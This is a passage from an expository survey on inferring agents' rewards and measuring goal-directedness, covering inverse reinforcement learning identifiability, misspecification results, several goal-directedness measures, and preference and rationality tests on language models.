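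Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is often harmless. An observer who only wants a good policy for the same lever can use either pair of rewards. But suppose the lever starts to deliver wheat nine times in ten, and not pecking is worth 0. If the rewards are equal, the pigeon should keep pecking. Under the other pair, pecking is worth −2.2 on average, so the pigeon should stop. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the chances change in enough states, the rewards that fitted the old environment can imply almost anything about the new one. The observer can avoid this by scoring only the state and the action, but then she can't say whether the pigeon prefers corn.

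### What new environments add

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that comes from having seen too little. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state. No experiment can determine the zero or the unit of such a reward, so they treat (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same reward. An observer can remove the remaining ambiguity by watching the agent in other environments.

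In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on the way. The observer can move the walls to find out whether y attracts the agent by itself. In another maze, the agent chooses y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. If each step multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, the seven extra steps reduce the value of x to about a fifth (0.8⁷), so y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x.

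An observer who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments to estimate an agent's scores. She could let the agent choose between many pairs of states at once and keep only the winners for the next experiment, finding the best of 100 states in seven experiments. Keeping the losers instead would find the worst in another seven. She could then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds as von Neumann and Morgenstern did with lotteries. Ten more experiments would place every state's score to within a thousandth of the range from worst to best.

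Real experimenters have less freedom, since a psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh simulated this with ten-by-ten mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the worst-estimated square by more than 5 on average. They found that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible was effective.

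Changing the discount can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents that are also rewarded for keeping their choices random. For example, with the large bonus and a discount of 0.95, the cleaning robot would lose 40 by staying in the kitchen for good and only 30 by leaving it for good, so it would leave. If the robot stays at both 0.9 and 0.95, the observer can rule out the large bonus. The observer could effectively change the discount by changing the chance that the run ends after each step.

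Recent work has mostly extended these limits to new settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with continuous states and actions, behaviour in one environment still cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or on events of probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes how economists and computer scientists each use a convention to pick one reward from the set, which makes the answer unique but adds no evidence for it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on stronger assumptions, such as a reward that is zero almost everywhere.

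Some researchers try to recover less than the full reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ in the right way, an observer can carry a partly identified reward over to a new environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) requires only a reward that makes a player respond to its opponent roughly as its true reward would. Even such a reward can be impossible to find if the observer has seen just one pair of policies.

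### When the agent makes mistakes

Suppose the robot chooses the kitchen only 80% of the time, whichever room it is in. An observer who assumes that it never makes mistakes has to conclude that it likes the rooms equally. She can instead use the Boltzmann model, in which the agent takes better actions more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)).

Q(a) is the total reward the agent would get by taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. β is the agent's precision. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. If two actions differ in Q by D, the odds that the agent chooses the better one over the other are exp(βD) to 1. An 80:20 split between them means odds of 4 to 1, so βD = ln 4, or about 1.39.

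The split determines only the product of the difference and the precision. The difference could be 1.39 with a precision of 1, or 0.139 with a precision of 10, so a robot with a weak preference can produce the same split as one with a strong preference if it chooses more carefully. Watching the robot for longer improves the estimate of the product but doesn't separate its two parts.

The observer can still compare how strong the agent's preferences are. If the agent splits one pair of actions 80:20 and another 94:6, the odds are 4 to 1 and about 16 to 1. Since ln 16 is twice ln 4, the difference in score between the second pair is about twice that between the first, provided the agent is equally careful both times. If it takes more care over choices with higher stakes, the comparison is wrong.

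Mistakes can therefore show how much better one option scores than another, which error-free choices between the same options would not. Skalse and colleagues find the same when a person compares recordings of an agent's behaviour. If the person's errors follow the Boltzmann model exactly, unlimited noisy comparisons rule out more rewards than unlimited error-free ones. But the errors don't help to distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Under all three of the robot's rewards, choosing the kitchen is better by exactly 1 in each room, so a robot with a precision of 1.39 would choose it 80% of the time in every room, whichever reward it had.

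### Rational, anti-rational or without a goal

The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent tends towards what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the agent's skill and biases. At least three such pairs fit the robot that always chooses the kitchen:

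| | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | 1 for choosing the kitchen, 0 for the hall | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| **Anti-rational** | −1 for choosing the kitchen, 0 for the hall | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| **Fixed rule** | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and chooses the kitchen |

All three explanations predict the same action in every situation, so observing the agent in new environments can't tell them apart. Any reward fits any policy, because the planner may ignore the reward. Someone who tries to help the agent could therefore do badly. Whatever she does, some reward that fits the agent's behaviour makes her loss at least half the worst possible loss.

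Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the reward and the planner. Given a program for any pair that fits, including the one an observer would consider reasonable, a short addition can compute the policy, and another can turn that policy into any of the three readings in the table. The program for each reading is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a short addition, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

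Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the reasonable reading of a human is longer than the readings in the table. It has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this with arguments but don't prove it. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the reasonable reading is a single symbol. Simplicity still doesn't single out the reasonable reading if we take running time into account, or if we restrict the length of just the reward or just the planner.

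The result shows that simplicity does not reveal where the planner ends and the reward begins. It shows less than it may seem to about whether the agent has a goal. The shortest fixed rule for a chess program may well contain a score for positions and a search for moves that raise it, so an observer who read that rule would find a goal in it, even though the official reward is zero.

### Evidence that could separate the readings

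Assumptions about typical errors rule out some readings. With a positive precision, the Boltzmann model excludes the anti-rational robot and also the fixed rule, because an agent with no reward would choose each room half the time. But people err systematically, and under this model someone who gives in to temptation every evening will appear to want to. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers goals together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. An observer could also study an agent's errors on tasks where she already knows its goal and assume that it makes similar errors elsewhere. The example of chocolate and wine suggests that this assumption can easily fail.

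An agent's internals may help identify its goal when its actions fit more than one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against a very confident Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call, but someone who reads the code can tell that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob to win.

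This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" tracks Alice's actual chance of winning. The observer can check by changing the cards and seeing whether the number changes. The observer still has to assume that the program serves Alice's goal, because an Alice who wanted to lose but had reversed the comparison by mistake could run the same code as an Alice who wanted money. This is implausible, but the observer can't rule it out from the code alone.

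Asking Alice what she wants would give the observer another action to interpret, and her answer would also have a rational and an anti-rational reading. People's answers also change with the circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which question order affected how people described their values. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which of the Allais choices were rational and then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds.

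Each of these replies adds an assumption that behaviour can't establish, so none of them refutes the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a small set of such assumptions will be enough. People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions.

### The cost of a wrong model

If the observer has to assume something about how the agent behaves, she needs to know how wrong that assumption can be before she infers the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the standard models. If she assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, any departure from that assumption can lead her to the wrong reward. The Boltzmann model tolerates more error. With it, she infers a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the agent takes every action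 sometimes and the best actions most often. If she wants the reward to rank all policies correctly, she can be wrong only about the model's precision parameter.

None of the standard models is robust to an error about the discount or about the chances of each result of an action. Suppose the robot gets a steady reward and its discount is 0.95, but the observer believes the discount is 0.9. All of the robot's behavior, including any Boltzmann errors, then fits the large bonus. But at the robot's real discount, the large bonus would make it best to leave the kitchen and stay in the hall, the opposite of what the robot does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that errors about the chances cause the same kind of failure for any policy that an observer could derive from the optimal Q values alone.

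Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct reward, but they left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how far apart two rewards are with a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. Subtracting one reward from the other wouldn't work, because multiplying a reward by a million leaves the choices unchanged. They concluded that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. For the robot, confusing a discount of 0.9 with 0.901 is enough to reverse the best policy if the kitchen's potential is above 1,000.

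These results concern the worst case. An observer who prefers small rewards would never choose a potential of 1,000, and she would attribute a steady reward to the robot at either discount. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards can remove the problem. If only one kind of move carries a reward, for example, the discount no longer affects which policies are best. But the observer supplies these limits, and they may be wrong. If the robot's discount were really 0.9 and its reward were the large bonus, she would wrongly predict that it would stay in the kitchen when the discount rose to 0.95.

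## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer who has picked one score from the many that fit still needs to check that it is useful, because the methods in the previous section will find a reward for anything that moves, even a falling stone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that attributing a goal to a thing is justified to the extent that it helps the observer predict what the thing will do. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act as such an agent would. If she takes the physical stance instead, she predicts from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

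Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, such as the network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo. The network may only react to the current board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

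### How much a goal improves on guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid and sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. An observer wants to know how well the mouse's moves fit a score of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

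She first needs to know what behaviour the score predicts. An agent may pursue a goal badly, so she considers every average score that some policy could achieve, not just the highest. For each one, she takes the most random policy that achieves it, so that she assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single choice, this policy is the Boltzmann model from the previous section, with the precision set to give that average score.

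She then checks how well each of these policies predicts the mouse. She takes the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each move the mouse made, averages these, and subtracts the same quantity for pure guessing. The measure is the highest result at any level of the score:

max over levels of E[ Σ ( ln P(chosen action) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where P is the probability under the most random policy at that level, n is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions.

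| Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Average score | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0 | 0 |
| **60%** | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| **80%** | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| **90%** | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| **100%** | 1 | −∞ |

The best prediction is 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. The bottom row scores −∞ because it gives zero probability to something the mouse does one time in five. For a mouse that always moves towards the cheese, the bottom row is the best prediction, and goal-directedness is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

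These numbers measure the evidence for the goal over guessing. After ten moves, the odds in the goal's favour would typically have risen about sevenfold for the first mouse and 1,024-fold for the second. But a mouse can be easy to predict even when the goal doesn't help. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so the score predicts its moves no better than a coin toss. Its goal-directedness towards the cheese is therefore 0, even though "it goes left" predicts every move.

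### Units, limits and avoidance

The unit of the score doesn't affect MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because when the scores double, the best precision halves and the predictions stay the same. The unit does matter in a simpler method, where the observer fixes the precision at 1 and puts the score straight into the Boltzmann formula. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, this method gives an average log probability of −0.13 with scores of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with scores of +2 and −2, so doubling the scores makes the mouse look more goal-directed.

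Multiplying the score by −1 also leaves the result unchanged. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time therefore has a goal-directedness of 0.19 towards it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently getting it. An observer who wants to distinguish pursuit from avoidance can make the number negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

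The measure is 0 for an agent that chooses completely at random. Its maximum is the sum of ln n over the agent's decisions, where n is the number of moves available at each decision. This is 0.69 for one choice between two moves and 6.9 for ten such choices, so the observer should report the maximum when she compares agents in different environments. An agent reaches the maximum if its policy is the only best one or the only worst one. If the mouse had three directions and two of them led to cheese, a mouse that always got the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.41 out of a possible 1.10, because the goal wouldn't predict which of the two directions it took.

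An agent also can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Suppose the observer scores the mouse on whether it rains. Every policy then has the same average score, and the most random policy with that score is the same as guessing. The gain is therefore 0 whatever the mouse does.

### When the goal is unknown

If the observer doesn't know which score the agent might be maximising, she can choose a class of scores and report the highest goal-directedness found for any score in that class. If she thinks the mouse cares only about whether it gets the cheese, she has three cases to consider, because only the order of the two outcomes matters. The mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it, or be indifferent.

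The measure is useless if the class of scores has no limits. If the class includes scores on the agent's own actions in each situation, every policy that never randomises has the maximum goal-directedness, for the same reason that Shah's score fitted every history. MacDermott and colleagues note that we would therefore learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They avoid the problem by scoring only chosen variables that exclude the actions, and mention penalising complicated scores as an alternative. Excluding actions may not be enough. The mouse that always goes left has a goal-directedness of 0.69 towards being on the left, and in a one-move environment this can't be distinguished from a habit of turning left.

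A class that is too narrow causes the opposite mistake. If the mouse is looking for water and the observer considers only goals about cheese, the mouse will seem to have no goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe their measure as the evidence of goals that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that an agent may have goals even when this evidence is lacking.

However, the observer doesn't always have to guess the final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. This makes goals easier to detect, but the observer can't tell from the measure whether the agent values tomorrow's state for its own sake or as a means.

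MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's goal-directedness towards the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well. When they instead used a neural network to search a class of scores for the one that best predicted the agent, the result stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a score that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official reward did. For the single square, the search gave a value below the official reward's 37.8, probably because the network missed the best score. The researchers warn that such a search gives only a lower bound.

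In a second experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time. With random actions on just 10% of steps, its goal-directedness towards the official reward was only 2.4. This is probably because the Boltzmann model assigns higher probability to mistakes that lose little reward than to mistakes that lose a lot, while this agent's random actions were as likely to take it towards the cliff as to waste a move. The measure depends on the observer's model of mistakes, even though she fits the precision to the agent.

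She also needs to run other policies in the agent's environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. Two nearly identical policies can get very different results if they differ on the first move and so spend their time in different places.

### Agents and devices

Guessing is a weak competitor, because the agent may follow a simple rule that has nothing to do with a goal. Orseau and colleagues instead compare two kinds of explanation. An agent picks the best action for some goal with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise makes a mistake. A device responds to its immediate input, with its own probability of each action for each input. The observer gives the two kinds equal prior probability and averages over the possible goals, error rates and response probabilities. The posterior odds are then

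P(behaviour | agent) ÷ P(behaviour | device).

Their formulas can be worked out by hand for the mouse. Suppose the observer watches ten moves, five with the cheese on each side.

| Behaviour | Probability if an agent | Probability if a device | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Towards the cheese 10 times** | 1/11 | 1/36 | 3.3 to 1 for agent |
| **Towards it 4 times in 5 on each side** | 1/495 | 1/900 | 1.8 to 1 for agent |
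| **Always left** | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 77 to 1 for device |

The device explanation needs a separate habit for each side, while the agent explanation needs only one goal and one error rate. The agent explanation is therefore simpler when the mouse follows the cheese, but it can't explain a mouse that always goes left. The odds for the first two mice are modest because a device with two habits also explains their choices well.

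Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. They compared treating the triangle as a device, which responds only to its last move and what is in front of it, with treating it as an agent, which tries to reach one of the balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because that balloon was hard to reach without aiming for it.

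Changing which explanations are compared can reverse the result. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. Treating the triangle as a device explained the run much better than treating it as an agent with one fixed goal, but the agent explanation did much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. The method also has no category for things that fit neither description. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, both explanations did badly, but the method still assigned a 92% probability to its being a device.

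The observer could make the device class as broad as possible by including every program and giving shorter programs more weight. But a device can then contain a general planner and a goal, so describing any agent as a device adds only the planner's fixed length to the description. This limits how strongly behaviour can favour an agent over a device. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Because this penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, everything may then look like an agent, so they suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

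### Physical patterns and random policies

For the mouse and the triangle, the observer knew what the agent was and which actions it could take. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, doesn't assume this knowledge. He wants to formalize the view that we should satisfy preferences, so he has to define which preferences a physical object has. His worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to a fixed rule, and an agent in them is just a pattern of cells.

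Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to infer the pattern's score. The observer gives each possible score a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability that the pattern would occur if it had that score. If there are two equally likely scores and the pattern is nine times as probable under the first, the first ends up with a probability of 90%. This method only compares the scores with one another, so it will attribute a preference even to a stone unless one of the scores represents indifference. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Oesterheld doesn't consider specific models of behaviour. An observer applying his method would have to supply one to calculate how probable the pattern is under each score.

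The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asks how rarely a random policy would do as well as the agent. Like Shah's score, the right beliefs can make any policy the best one, for example if the agent believes that doing anything else leads to disaster. Kosoy therefore counts the complexity of the score and the beliefs against the attribution. For a given score and beliefs, the measure is

−log₂(share of random policies whose average score is at least as high as the agent's).

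If the mouse never randomises, it has four possible policies: move towards the cheese, move away from it, always go left, or always go right. Only the first gets the cheese every time, so it scores −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0, because all four policies do at least as well. Kosoy's measure therefore needs no adjustment to distinguish pursuing the cheese from avoiding it.

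However, the result depends on how the observer draws the random policies. The mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time also scores 2 bits, because only one of the four policies does at least as well. She could instead draw each policy's probability of moving towards the cheese uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each side. Then 8% of policies do at least as well as this mouse, and it scores about 3.6 bits. The perfect mouse's score becomes infinite, because the probability of drawing a policy that matches it is zero.

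| | Prior | Error model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MacDermott and colleagues** | None; uses the best-fitting score in a chosen class | Boltzmann, with the best-fitting precision | Guessing |
| **Orseau and colleagues** | Half on agents, half on devices, then spread over goals and rules | A mistake with probability ε, all mistakes equally likely | Devices |
| **Oesterheld** | A probability for each score | None specified | The other scores |
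| **Kosoy** | Favours simple scores and beliefs | None; compares average scores | Random policies |

The choice of baseline seems to matter most in practice. A goal can easily beat guessing and still predict worse than a simple rule. An observer who suspects that an agent is just following a habit should therefore compare the goal's predictions with those of a habit, as Orseau and colleagues do.

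Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that they describe as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's and Orseau's. It is the ratio between a policy's probability of arising as a near-optimal policy for a random reward and its probability of being drawn at random. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio. In small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which counted against goal-directedness. This makes sense when an agent has to travel to reach a reward, but it could mislead an observer about a robot that has already reached its goal.

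### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want the cheese now or want to keep it for later. The observer has to choose among these descriptions, and her result depends on the choice. They conclude that she learns how well her model fits the mouse rather than discovering a property of the mouse itself.

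They also think Dennett's view undermines the attempt. If usefulness for prediction justifies attributing a goal, then several attributions can be equally justified in different contexts. A researcher who treats one of them as the system's real goal is no longer taking the intentional stance.

MacDermott and colleagues' paper contains most of a reply. Their measure is always relative to a score, or to a class of scores on variables that the observer names. If she states these openly, another observer who uses them with the same environment and policy will get the same number. The number is therefore objective once she has chosen a description, but her choice of description isn't, as with the description of options earlier. She can often test that choice, though. For example, a mouse that wants relief from hunger should go for bread when there is no cheese, while a mouse that wants cheese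 in particular should not. None of this shows that the measure finds the agent's one true goal, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples are less convincing. In one, a grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They object that the highest possible goal-directedness is then 0, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed towards cheese. This is true, but it means that attributing the goal never predicts behaviour better than guessing. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how the observer models this, but if all policies have the same average score, the definition gives 0 however she draws the causal links.

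Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice raises a harder problem. Each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and on what it thinks the other expects. The observer can treat the second mouse as part of the environment if its behaviour stays the same. If it adapts to the first, she has to model the two mice as players in a game, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation quickly becomes unmanageable. They would rather place agents in realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges. They also accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate, so the disagreement is smaller than their title suggests.

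### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may not be trying very hard, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

(actual average score − random average score) ÷ (average score with full use of its abilities − random average score).

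With scores of +1 and −1, the mouse averages 0.6, and a mouse that chooses at random averages 0. If the mouse's sense of smell is accurate 80% of the time, 0.6 is the best it can do, and the ratio is 1. If its sense of smell is perfect, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio above 1 would mean that the observer had underestimated the mouse's abilities.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, a model had to pick two blocks to make the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block that accurately and stacked the two that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into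 two towers of nearly equal height, or build towers while the environment sometimes changed the model's action or showed it an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the ratio reflects something about the model as well as the task. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced these eight, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

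The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. A model that made little effort on both would seem less able than it was, so its ratio would be too high. The method also tests only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short may be pursuing brevity when it stops measuring.

### Judging actions by the agent's own beliefs

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where things are. If the mouse always goes where it smells cheese and the smell is accurate 80% of the time, an observer who records what it smells will find a goal-directedness of 0.69, compared with 0.19 if she records only where the cheese is. She usually can't observe what a language model takes to be true, but she can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

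Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, measured how well a goal predicts the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. They gave the model text maps of grids between 7 and 15 squares wide and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys are worth collecting.

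Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is in each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. For each move, they worked out which actions would be best if the probe's map were correct, and about 83% of the model's actions were among these. Of the actions that were not best on the real grid, 58% were best on the probe's map, so the model may make many of its mistakes because it represents the grid inaccurately.

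Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The model's actions also fitted the real grid slightly better than the probe's map in most conditions. Arghal and colleagues think this is because the map gives the goal a single position when the model's own representation is blurred. The fit improved when they allowed several likely positions for the model and the goal, but it would tend to improve even if their explanation were wrong, because more actions then count as correct.

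Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's next move. The probes were right 42% of the time before the model reasoned in text and 66% of the time afterwards (guessing would be right 25% of the time). Meanwhile, the accuracy of the grid map that a probe read from the model fell from 75% to 60%. The model may replace information about the grid with information about its next move as it reasons, or it may store the map in a form the probe can't read.

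A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the map their probes had found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice of action changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, either where the text described the grid or just before the model gave its action. Replacing a single layer's activations at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect, so they haven't yet shown that the map guides the model's actions.

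## Tests on language models

Language models are convenient subjects for these tests because an observer can offer a model thousands of menus, restart it for each one, and sometimes read the numbers that determine its answer. But every option reaches the model as text, so the observer has to decide when two wordings describe the same option, and whether the model is choosing something or only answering a question about it. Researchers have handled these problems in different ways, and some of their results seem to conflict.

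### Budgets with two goods

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, payments over time, other people's payoffs and food. The model's efficiency index averaged more than 0.997 in each area, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The researchers ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans. The model's scores stayed about the same when they varied the demographic details in the prompt or the setting that controls how random its answers are.

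Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, accepts that these tests were powerful enough for their purpose, but points out that they used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, the tests couldn't have revealed a cycle like the one among the three kilos of fruit. Andrews suggests richer settings, since a model's choices are much cheaper to collect than a person's. Even then, a high index may reflect a simple habit, such as always spending the same amount on each good. A model with this habit will pass the tests whatever the budgets, because it acts as if it maximised the product of the quantities.

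Choices that violate GARP can still have an efficiency index of 1 if there are ties in cost. Andrews also shows that such ties have zero probability if the observer draws prices at random from a continuous range, provided the model spends its whole budget and responds only to the current prices and income.

He recommends testing a model in one role at a time. He cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. This need not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding about demographic details, because the two studies changed different parts of the prompt.

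### Scores for described outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences over states of the world. They described 500 outcomes in words, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a program picked the pairs likely to be most informative. The researchers asked about each selected pair repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

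They fitted a Thurstone model to these frequencies. In this model, an outcome's score varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. This is weaker evidence, because a model that doesn't rank two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". Asking each question in both orders can also mislead, because a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time and so seems indifferent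 between all of them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same method on seven newer models. The outcomes in one domain were political policies. In the other three, they were numbers of lives saved among followers of different religions, animals of different species, or citizens of different countries. For each model and domain, they fitted scores to some of the choices and used the scores to predict others. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and between 88.9% and 100% in each of the 28 cases, whereas guessing would be right half the time. The scores therefore predicted choices from new menus, although those menus used the same question and the same kind of outcome.

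### One ranking or several

A score can predict most choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such patterns in seven models with publicly available weights. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50, choosing which of two cities is larger, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. Each model was given every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels.

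Chawla and colleagues tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks cherries over bananas 70% of the time and bananas over apples 80% of the time, the condition requires it to pick cherries over apples at least 80% of the time. Any agent that adds the same kind of random noise to a fixed score for each option satisfies this condition. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short and compared this with the shortfall that chance would produce. For nearly every combination of model and task, they rejected the hypothesis that a single noisy score explains the choices. When they held the wording and the order fixed, they still found significant violations in every combination.

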